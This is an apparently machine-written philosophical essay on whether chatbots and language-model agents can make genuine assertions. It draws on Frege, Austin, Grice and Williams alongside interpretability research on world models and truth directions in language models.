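# Can machines make genuine assertions? Self-correction, fallibility and justification in artificial agents

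## What an assertion is, and which machines are in question

To assert something is to claim that it is true, for example that oranges are citrus fruits or that a lump is benign. People assert things to share information, coordinate plans and defend arguments, and their listeners rely on what they say. Philosophers have had theories of assertion since the late nineteenth century and still disagree about what it requires. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now produce sentences that look like assertions, and many people act on them. Whether a chatbot claims anything in the sense that a doctor or a witness does depends partly on how chatbots work and partly on what assertion is.

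Making an assertion takes more than producing a true sentence. The true sentence "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" could appear in any of six settings. Ants crawling over sand happen to trace it, a sound technician says it to test a microphone, an actor playing a geographer speaks it on stage, a sign on the road into the city displays it, a teacher says it to her class, and a chatbot prints it when a user asks what the capital of Chad is. The ant and microphone examples come from *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), a paper on whether chatbots can assert. There is little doubt that nobody in those two cases has claimed anything about Chad, and the teacher clearly has. Classifying the actor and the sign takes a little more theory, and classifying the chatbot takes much more.

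### Force and content

Philosophers separate the content of an utterance from its force. Content is what the sentence expresses, the part that can be true or false. Force is what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, asking whether it holds or supposing it for the sake of argument. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguishes merely thinking a thought from judging and asserting it. A person judges when she inwardly recognises that the thought is true, and asserts when she communicates that recognition.

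A conditional shows why it matters to separate a proposition from the act of asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." A speaker who says this asserts the whole conditional but does not assert that it is raining, and she may have no idea whether it is. The words "it is raining" still have their usual meaning. Suppose she looks out of the window, adds "it is raining" and concludes that there will be umbrella salesmen. Her conclusion follows only if she is now asserting the same proposition that she left unasserted in the conditional. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the name "the Frege point" to the idea that a proposition can occur asserted or unasserted without any change in content. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held the same view, and observed that a single proposition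 can be affirmed, denied, doubted, asked as a question or given as a command.

Geach argued that, with a few exceptions, no word marks a sentence as an assertion. Even "it is true that" doesn't, because a speaker can put "it is true that it is raining" after an "if" without asserting that it is raining. One exception is "the fact that". Someone who asks "Is the minister aware of the fact that N'djamena is the capital of Chad?" also asserts that N'djamena is the capital of Chad. Frege had to invent a special sign, ⊢, to mark assertion in his logical notation. Donald Davidson later argued that no such sign could mark assertion in ordinary speech, because actors and jokers would use it too.

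Nobody can tell from the printed words alone whether a chatbot's sentence is an assertion. According to Geach, print gives readers at most a presumption that the author of a non-fiction work is asserting any suitable sentence that stands by itself between full stops. This explains the road sign fairly well, since some authority put it up and asserts something by means of it. If carpenters built an identical sign for a film set, nobody would be asserting anything. But the presumption concerns authors, and whether a chatbot's reply has an author in this sense is part of the dispute.

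### What speakers do with words

The British philosopher J. L. Austin turned Frege's idea of force into a general theory of speech acts, the things people do in speaking. He distinguished several levels of speech act, three of which matter here. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with certain meanings in a grammatical construction. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, asking, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is the effect she brings about in her hearers by doing that, such as convincing or frightening them. When the teacher says that N'djamena is the capital of Chad, she utters a meaningful English sentence, asserts something about Chad, and may convince the class. A rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether the speaker can perform the act by saying "I hereby" do it. She can say "I hereby assert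 that N'djamena is the capital", but she can't convince the class by saying "I hereby convince you".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a technician in a windowless room who tests a microphone by saying "It's raining" while it happens to be raining outside. He reaches only the first level, because he has said something true without asserting it. The ants do not reach even that level, since they are not using words. A traveller who read the sand might still come away with a correct belief about Chad, much as people learn things from footprints and clouds. Similarly, the fact that people learn from chatbots every day does not prove that chatbots make assertions.

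An actor on stage fails to assert for a different reason. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin describes an actor's words as "in a peculiar way hollow or void" and their use as parasitic on ordinary language. He was writing mainly about utterances such as promises and bets, but he extended the remark to every kind of utterance. When a character asserts that N'djamena is the capital, the actor does not assert it, and nobody in the audience could fairly complain to him if the playwright had got the city wrong.

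Austin also thought that an illocutionary act normally needs a hearer who takes it in the right way. This seems too strong for assertion. Suppose Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has not told Lisa anything, because telling requires a hearer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion points out, it is still natural to say that he asserted it.

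Assertion is easiest to distinguish from similar speech acts by what a listener may fairly demand of the speaker. If a pupil says "I guess N'djamena is the capital," then according to Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024), a listener may ask "What makes you think that?" but it would be odd to ask "Do you really know that?" The pupil can reply that it was only a guess, but a teacher who asserts it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts draws a similar distinction. Someone who asserts must be able to answer "How do you know?" or else retract, someone who conjectures owes at least some reason, and someone who guesses owes none. Marsili is stricter in letting the listener ask a guesser for a reason, but both treat assertion as the more demanding act.

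Supposing carries even less liability. A person who says "Suppose N'djamena is the capital; then the embassy will be there" has made no mistake about Chad if it turns out not to be. Someone who quotes an atlas answers only for reporting it accurately, and may add that the atlas is wrong. Testifying carries more liability, since a witness in court asserts something and also invokes her authority as a witness. Philosophers also use "testimony" more loosely, for learning from what other people say.

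### Four families of accounts

Almost everyone agrees that the teacher asserts. What makes it so is another matter, and most answers belong to one of four families.

| Asserting as | What the teacher does | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing belief | Expresses the belief that N'djamena is the capital, or represents herself as having it | Beliefs, or the capacity for them |
| Intending to inform | Intends her pupils to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention | Intentions about an audience |
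| Acting under a norm | Performs an act subject to a special rule, for example "assert only what you know" | To be subject to that rule |
| Undertaking a commitment | Becomes answerable if it is false, and takes on a duty to defend it or withdraw it | To be able to take on that duty |

The belief view is the oldest, and its obvious difficulty is that liars assert things they don't believe. A teacher who thinks the capital of Chad is Moundou, but says "N'djamena" to keep her job, has still asserted that it is N'djamena. Later versions therefore hold that a speaker represents herself as believing what she asserts, whether or not she does. G. E. Moore noticed a puzzle that supports these versions. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true of somebody, yet it sounds absurd as an assertion.

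The second family derives from Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of what it is for a speaker to mean something. Grice held that the speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe it at least partly because of that recognition. He added the third requirement to exclude cases such as Herod presenting Salome with the head of St John. Herod openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but she can see it for herself without taking his word. But the requirement also seems to exclude a mathematics teacher who proves a theorem to her class, since she wants the pupils to believe it because of the proof, not because she wants them to.

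Timothy Williamson gave the norm view its modern form in the 1990s. He compared assertion to a game and proposed that its constitutive rule is to assert only what one knows. His rivals replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. On the norm view, a speaker asserts when the rule applies to her, even if she breaks it.

Peirce, an early source of the commitment view, likened asserting to signing a contract. Marsili divides the speaker's commitment into two parts. The speaker is accountable, so others may criticise her if what she said is false, and she is responsible for responding when somebody legitimately questions whether it is true. She can respond by giving reasons, deferring to whoever she relied on, or taking the claim back. Marsili adds that commitment alone is not enough for assertion, because the speaker must acquire it by explicitly presenting something as true.

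These views overlap, and some philosophers combine them. Peirce himself held that an asserter also gives evidence of her belief and tries to convince others. The choice between the views hardly matters for the ants, the technician and the teacher, but it does for the chatbot, because a machine could have internal states that work much like beliefs even if nobody could hold it to account.

### From base model to agent

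The machines in question are language models and the systems that engineers build around them. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Many now take images and sound as well. After this first stage of training, the network is called a base model. Given "The capital of Chad is", it will probably continue with "N'Djamena". If the same words come from a character in a comic novel who is bad at geography, it may well name another place, and by the standard of its training that is just as good. Fine-tuning is further training, often on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, that makes helpful or correct replies more likely. A chatbot is a fine-tuned model set up to exchange messages with a user. An agent is a fine-tuned model that is connected to tools, such as a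 search engine or a program that runs code, and operated in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step, until the task is done. An agent that prints "All the tests passed" may therefore have just run the tests, whereas a base model that prints the same sentence has only continued a text.

### The thesis of chatbot assertion

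Williams and Bayne's "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" holds that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of what current chatbots produce counts as assertion. They limit the thesis to chatbots that run on language models. There is no serious reason to think that ELIZA, a 1960s program that held simple typed conversations, asserted anything. They argue that the thesis should be taken seriously, though they do not regard it as proved.

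Part of the case rests on the function of the outputs. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a base model's outputs may have no function beyond being statistically probable, but that the right kind of fine-tuning can give them the function of being true or informative. Williams and Bayne add that many of the ways people use chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This fits the common idea that assertion aims at truth. Having such a function distinguishes a chatbot from the ants, whose sentence has no function, but not from a thermometer, which also exists to be informative and which few people would credit with assertions.

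Chatbots appear to ask questions, recommend, warn, quote and play as well as state facts, and it is natural to describe these as differences in force. Researchers already do so implicitly. When they complain that a model "hallucinates", they mean that it has presented a falsehood as fact, and they do not make the same complaint about a false sentence in a short story that the user asked for. This is good evidence that the outputs differ in a way that matters to users. It is weaker evidence that chatbots make assertions, because an actor also does all of these things, but only as part of the play.

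The behaviour that follows a claim is harder to dismiss. People expect an asserter to defend her claim against reasonable challenges, explain her grounds, avoid immediately contradicting herself, and retract the claim if it turns out to lack support. Advanced chatbots meet these expectations imperfectly but, in Williams and Bayne's judgment, to an impressive degree. A user who doubts that N'djamena is the capital can ask for reasons and get some, or produce a better source and get a correction. Thermometers, clocks and recorded announcements do none of this. Williams and Bayne don't infer from this behaviour alone that a chatbot is a speaker. The commitment view shows why they are right, because it requires an asserter to be under an obligation to answer challenges, as the teacher is even when she refuses, and a chatbot might answer every challenge without being under any such obligation.

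## Meaning and world models

A common objection to the idea that chatbots assert things is that they do not understand what they print. Semantic understanding is a grasp of what words mean. Someone who understands "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" knows roughly what would make it true and can reason with it, for instance concluding that a new embassy in Chad will probably open in N'djamena. This is separate from whether the words have a meaning, since people sometimes produce meaningful words they do not understand.

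In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green describes someone who says the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what either means. The words still mean that the dog barks. But the speaker has not claimed that a dog is barking, because he does not know that his words are about dogs.

Assertion requires some understanding, though apparently not much. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano and couldn't tell him from any other mathematician. When she repeats the sentence to her teacher, she says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), and it is natural to say that she asserted it. A chatbot that can paraphrase its sentence about N'djamena and draw conclusions from it shows more outward signs of understanding than Lucy does. Some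 philosophers, however, think that a chatbot's sentence has no meaning for anyone to understand.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises, the first of which is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on which she has in mind. Now suppose she thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If this prediction is right, her intention helped to fix the meaning of "bat" even though her listeners had good reason to interpret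 it differently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point beyond ambiguous words. They argue that every word is open to many interpretations, because nothing in its shape ties it to one language rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention settles which variety she is speaking. She need not make a conscious decision. In Sita's case, it is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, led her to say the sentence.

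Their second premise is that language models lack even these undemanding intentions. Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which often don't line up with the smallest meaningful parts of words. Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that the network computes with, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same sort of network can process amino acids or brain scans, so nothing indicates to it that its input is language. It is trained to predict tokens, so any intentions it has are intentions to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a chatbot's sentence has only "ersatz meaning", which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They would say the same of a sentence that an ant traced in the sand.

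The point about "bat" applies only to the vector that enters the network. Later layers adjust each word's vector in light of the words around it, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. The point about training is also questionable. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens. Fine-tuning trains it for other objectives, and a training objective does not describe everything a system does to meet it. Neither criticism undermines the further point that people could interpret any set of vectors in many ways, so something else must determine what the vectors stand for.

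### Borrowed words, inferences and slips of the tongue

That something else may be the community whose language the model learned from. Lucy refers to Peano because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a language model can refer in the same way, since its training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not referring to the emperor when he uses it. Borrowing a name therefore requires an intention to use it as others do. They add that if a shared name refers to its main source in the training data, a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer.

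Koch (2025), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, answers that engineers build language models to continue the usage in their training data, and that this provides the continuity Kripke expected from a speaker's intention. This seems a good answer for ordinary names. Someone who names his aardvark "Napoleon" fails to refer to the emperor because he has decided to depart from common usage, and a chatbot answering a history question has made no such decision. The answer helps less with a name like Muhammad, which many people share, because who is meant depends on the conversation.

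Another reply is that a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. On this view, to mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". In Robert Brandom's version, the inferences matter because speakers hold one another to them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models learn such roles from text, which contains plenty of evidence about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND gate, an electronic circuit, has the same structure, and its two states may stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim lights. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express propositions.

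Their objection is stronger for a single word than for a whole vocabulary. Far fewer interpretations fit the combined roles of "capital", "city", "river" and "Chad" than fit one gate, though there might still be more than one. Millière and Buckner also point out that Ned Block's original version of the theory required links to perception and action as well as links among words. A model that processes only text has no straightforward links of that kind, while one that takes images and operates tools has some.

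Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She did not intend to use the word "rats", yet her answer is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

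Stone and Stojnić argue that which word a speaker has used depends on the process that produced it. When people talk, an unconscious process selects an item from a mental store of words. An item counts as the word "rats", for example, because it traces back through other speakers to the introduction of that word. Language models, they argue, do something similar. During training, the vectors for "racket" when it appears near words like "tennis" and "serve" move away from the vectors for "racket" when it appears near "din" and "banging", and the trained network selects between them when it produces text. Convention then gives the word its meaning, much as a chess program's output counts as a move although the program does not intend to follow the rules. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions also determine what words such as "she" refer to in a given conversation.

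The slips show that a speaker need not intend each particular word, which undermines the argument from "bat". But they prove less than Stone and Stojnić need, because the contestant did intend to speak English and answer a question, and a defender of the first premise could say that this background intention gives her stray word its meaning. Still, together with Koch's point about continuity, the slips make the case for meaningful outputs stronger than the case against.

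This conclusion is modest, since Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentence means, and Green takes no position on whether language models understand or assert anything. If they are right, a chatbot's sentence about N'djamena is a true English sentence, unlike the pattern the ants left in the sand. But the technician's "It's raining" was also a true English sentence, even though he wasn't claiming anything.

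### What a world model is

Understanding seems to require some grasp of what words are about, as well as of the words themselves. Researchers have looked for this grasp in the internal states of language models. Millière and Buckner argue that for such a state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to produce its behaviour, and the state must be capable of error. If a nerve cell in a frog fires at flies and occasionally at a bee, there must be some reason to count its response to the bee as a mistake. Otherwise, the cell merely responds to flies-or-bees. They find that reason in the state's function, which in a language model may come from the training that selected the state for a certain role.

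A system has a world model when the relations among its representations match the relations among things in some domain, and the system's success depends on that match. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, whether or not the system uses it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a stricter account, describing the world models in human understanding as compressed models that capture causes and that people can use to run simulations.

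A system that stores only correlations can give the same answers as one with a world model until circumstances change. If it has learned how often "N'djamena" appears near "Chad" and "capital", it will complete many sentences correctly, even if nothing inside it is arranged as the places are. But when a bridge closes, a system with a model of the streets can work out which routes are still open, while one with only a list of familiar routes can't work out new ones.

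A world model also differs from a belief. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed takes it to be closed, and reasons and acts accordingly. A chatbot may use a model of a house to track where the suspects are in a user's detective story, but that is no reason to think it takes the house to be real.

### An internal game board

The clearest evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes the set-up. The network received 20 million such lists and no information about the board, the discs or the players, yet it became nearly perfect at producing legal moves.

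To see whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read a fact from a network's internal states. Each of the 64 probes classified one square as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. Li and colleagues then altered the internal states to encode a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

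These probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes, which can do little more than add up weighted numbers. They could read the board when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". Altering the states these probes identified also changed the model's moves.

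Later work has confirmed the main result and corrected part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with predictions made from the moves alone. A predictor that records who placed each disc, but never flips any, gets 80% of squares right when the labels are black and white. The linear probe gets 74%, so its score is no evidence of an internal board. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs", the same predictor gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, which is good evidence that the network's states reflect the flips. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence for an internal board.

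Millière and Buckner cite studies suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together predict reliably. They also report no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal model of the board. So Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense defined above, but there is little reason to think it has one in Mitchell's more demanding sense.

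### Maps of real places

Most assertions are about a world much less orderly than a game board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death, and scored the probes by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

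Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors in place of Llama-2's internal states. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and is the same in every sentence. One set of vectors represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Another had a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so it could distinguish two towns with the same name. The table gives Barenholtz's results for the places and people that have an article vector.

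| Basis for the prediction | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error for places | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Internal states of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 is much more precise about places. But assigning every place the average position of its country would score at least 0.96, so a high score may reflect little more than sorting places into countries, which word associations can largely do. Barenholtz also withheld one continent at a time from the probes' training, and every kind of probe did worse on the withheld continents than a guess at the average position.

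Garg's results support the world map more strongly. The spelling of place names alone gives an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States, and the published probes close 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. For places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no evidence of a city map. Barenholtz's comparison is the harder test, because a network that had only learned which words go with which countries would also do better than spelling.

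None of these probes shows that Llama-2 uses the information. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used a simpler setting to test whether a model uses such information. They trained probes to read the positions of objects from the model's internal states and then intervened on those states. They took the results as evidence that language models have spatial world models.

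Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* reports that MIT researchers studied models that gave nearly flawless driving directions but failed when the researchers introduced unexpected changes. The city maps the researchers recovered from the models contained impossible structures, which the models' accuracy on ordinary directions would not have revealed. The researchers also devised tests of coherence, which check whether a model treats two routes to the same place as leaving the same options, and whether it distinguishes routes that lead to different places.

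Some critics think that language models have no models of the world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk from token to token. The same process produces true and false sentences about Chad, and a sentence is true when the probable words happen to match the facts. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but on this view they get no closer to judging what is true.

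This is a fair description of how a chatbot picks its next token, and the driving directions show how far a system can get without a coherent map. But a system that works by assigning probabilities can still have a world model. Othello-GPT assigns probabilities to moves, and altering its internal board alters those probabilities. The sceptics have a stronger case with Llama-2 and real places, where word associations may explain much of what the probes found. That doesn't show that the far more capable models released since 2023 lack world models.

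### What a world model adds to an assertion

Even if a language model had an excellent model of Chad, that would not be enough for it to make assertions about the country. A good paper map is also a model of Chad, since its marks are arranged like the places they stand for. If the printer puts N'Djamena two hundred kilometres too far north, the map is wrong, but it still doesn't assert anything. A publisher who sells the map in an atlas may be claiming that the city is where the map shows it, while a novelist could print the same map at the front of a thriller without claiming anything.

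A weather simulation goes further than a map. It calculates what will happen, and meteorologists can change its starting conditions to see what would have happened instead, so it has much of what Mitchell asks for. Still, the simulation does not assert that it will rain tomorrow. Stone and Stojnić mention software that turns simulation results into written forecasts. If anyone asserts that rain is coming, it is most plausibly the people who issue the forecast, and adding sentences to the simulation does not obviously make it a speaker too.

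A world model gives a system content, and something to be wrong about. If a chatbot's reply about N'Djamena comes from internal states that track facts about Chad, then the reply is about Chad partly because of those states and partly because of the history of the English words. A world model also makes the system's mistakes easier to classify. Millière and Buckner describe a test for cases where a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the model's internal state registers the subject as plural, and whether correcting that state corrects the verb. If both hold, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. A similar test for geography could distinguish a chatbot that represents Chad's capital incorrectly from one that represents it correctly but prints something else.

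A world model does not give an output assertoric force. The same model could underlie an answer, a supposition, a lie or a line in a story, and Othello-GPT's internal board underlies moves that claim nothing. A speaker can also make an assertion without a good model of its subject. Lucy knows almost nothing about Peano beyond his name and one false sentence, but she still tells her teacher that he proved the theorem, although she does believe what she says.

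## Belief, intention and sincerity

Lucy believes what she tells her teacher, but a speaker can assert something she doesn't believe. The geography teacher who says "N'djamena" only to keep her job does this. She still has a view about the capital, which her words conceal. A talking clock has no view about the time to conceal. Williams and Bayne find it plausible that an asserter must at least be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. They report that Mallory (2023) used this requirement to argue that chatbots cannot assert.

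### A machine that cannot lie

In *Problems of the Self* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information through sensors, draws something like inferences from it and prints its conclusions. The machine also distinguishes the propositions it puts forward as true from those it adopts only for the sake of argument. Williams nevertheless denied that it had beliefs, because there is a direct route from its internal state to its printout. If the state corresponds to a plane leaving at six and the machine prints "seven", something has broken. The machine cannot try to make anyone think "seven" while taking the answer to be six. Williams called its states "B-states" and held that it makes assertions only in "an impoverished sense", since the ordinary concept of assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes.

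Williams thought that full belief requires the possibility of insincerity and of reticence, which is keeping a belief to oneself. This seems too strong, because a witness who could never bring herself to lie would still have beliefs and make assertions. But unlike Williams's machine, which decides nothing, she does decide what to say.

Williams was willing to say that the machine knows things. In his example, a woman having an affair tells her lover, "He knows." It would be absurd for the lover to reply that the man doesn't really know, because he only heard it from the gossip next door. "He knows" means roughly that the truth has reached him through a chain of information that starts near the facts, and a machine can get information this way too. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that language models have beliefs because they know many things and knowledge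 is a kind of belief. If Williams is right, this argument fails, because a chatbot could know that N'djamena is the capital of Chad without believing it.

Chatbots differ from his machine because their output does not follow directly from whatever internal state corresponds to a fact. The same chatbot can give the right capital, withhold it from a user who wants to guess, or supply a wrong one for a multiple-choice quiz. It remains open whether a chatbot forms anything like the intentions of a speaker who decides what to say, and whether its internal state is enough like a belief.

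### Thinking about the hearer

The three intentions in Grice's analysis all concern the hearer's mind. To assert that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, a chatbot would have to intend its user to believe this, to recognize that it intends this, and to believe it on the basis of that recognition. The chatbot would therefore have to do a lot of reasoning about its user's thoughts.

The analysis also has trouble with human speakers. P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1964 that a speaker could have all three intentions but want the hearer to think she didn't, in which case she would not be communicating openly. Requiring a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the third, allows the same concealment one level up. John Searle proposed a single intention that refers to itself, so that the speaker intends the hearer to understand her by recognising that very intention. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson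 objected that spelling out its content produces an infinite sequence, which no human mind could hold. And a politician who repeats a denial, knowing that nobody will believe it, is asserting something without intending to convince anyone.

Robert Stalnaker's theory, from the 1970s, suggests a different requirement, that a speaker keep track of what her hearers accept. People in a conversation share a common ground, the propositions that they all accept for its purposes. Stalnaker represents it by a context set, *C*, which contains every possible world (every complete way things might be) in which all those propositions are true. If a speaker asserts *p* and the others accept it, they discard the worlds in which *p* is false, and the new context set is *C* ∩ *p*. One of his rules is that *p* should be true in some worlds in *C* but not in all of them, because telling people what everyone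 already takes for granted achieves nothing, and asserting what contradicts it is self-defeating. Conjectures and suppositions change the common ground in the same way, so the theory does not define assertion.

Critics of the view that chatbots can make assertions object that chatbots lack a grasp of other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind. Williams and Bayne describe early studies that found theory of mind in language models and more careful studies, up to 2024, that found it brittle at best. Those studies tested models that are now old, so they cannot settle what chatbots can do in 2026.

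A better reply is that Grice's requirement would exclude people too. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is at least close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Yet children under three arguably cannot represent other people's beliefs and intentions as Grice's analysis requires. Adults can, but Williams and Bayne cite evidence that in ordinary conversation adults mostly rely on cruder habits, and work out what the other person thinks only when they need to. A defender of Grice could answer that adults have the ability even when they don't use it, and that toddlers do not quite assert. This is a fair answer about toddlers, but it gives up the claim that each assertion involves Grice's three intentions. It leaves a much weaker requirement, that the speaker be sensitive to what the audience knows and needs to know. A chatbot that explains Chad's geography differently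 to a child and to a diplomat shows some of this sensitivity.

There is less evidence about intentions. Todd and colleagues (2023) found what they call function vectors, compact internal states that correspond to a task such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Researchers can start or stop the task across a wide range of texts by inserting or disrupting its vector. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states guide action somewhat as intentions do. But a state that makes a model name the capital of whatever country comes up falls short of an intention to inform a particular user about Chad.

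### When an internal state counts as a belief

A system can have a world model without having beliefs. *Are language models rational?* explains the difference by the standard that applies to beliefs, which, unlike suppositions and fantasies, are defective if they are untrue.

One way to look for beliefs in a language model is to consider only its behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model that believes *P* consistently outputs *P*, or something similar, when directly asked about it. This is easy to test, but a model trained to give the same false answer every time would count as believing it, whatever its internal states, so nobody could call that answer a lie.

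Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to produce its output. An experimenter can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true. A language model has no use for a dollar, but researchers can read and alter every number in its network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for such a state, each of which it may meet to a greater or lesser degree.

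| Requirement | What it asks of the state | A failure would be |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It matches the facts on questions the model should be able to answer | "Paris is in France" comes out false |
| Coherence | It fits together across negations, combinations and rewordings | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out true |
| Uniformity | It takes the same form whatever the subject | It works for cities but not for numbers |
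| Use | It affects the output as a belief would | Altering it leaves every answer unchanged |

Accuracy alone does not show that a model's internal state is a belief, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, will match the truth on nearly any list of settled facts. Such states may also be fairly coherent. Testing whether the model uses the state provides further evidence. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it now recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief.

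Uniformity is the easiest of the four criteria to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly because a state that took a different form for every subject would be of little use to researchers. But a mind could store its beliefs in different forms for different subjects and still have them.

Belief is also connected to action in a way that these requirements only partly capture. Bernard Williams gives the example of a man who walks firmly onto a bridge. Unless the man wants to stay out of the river, this does not show that he believes the bridge is safe. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), conclude that language models represent the world, but that it remains open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Agents provide more evidence about this than chatbots that only answer questions. If an agent's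 tests fail and it repairs the code, its behaviour is consistent with believing that the code is faulty and having the goal of making it work.

### Directions that track truth

When a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in that space along which true sentences tend to lie at one end and false ones at the other.

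Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did well at telling true sentences from false ones by a model's activations. But their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

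Marks and Tegmark (2024) chose their sentences more carefully and also tested whether models use the direction they had found. They asked models from Meta's LLaMA family whether a statement was true or false, and shifted the activations along that direction. The shift made two models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence of something like belief than a successful probe alone, because the state affected the answer.

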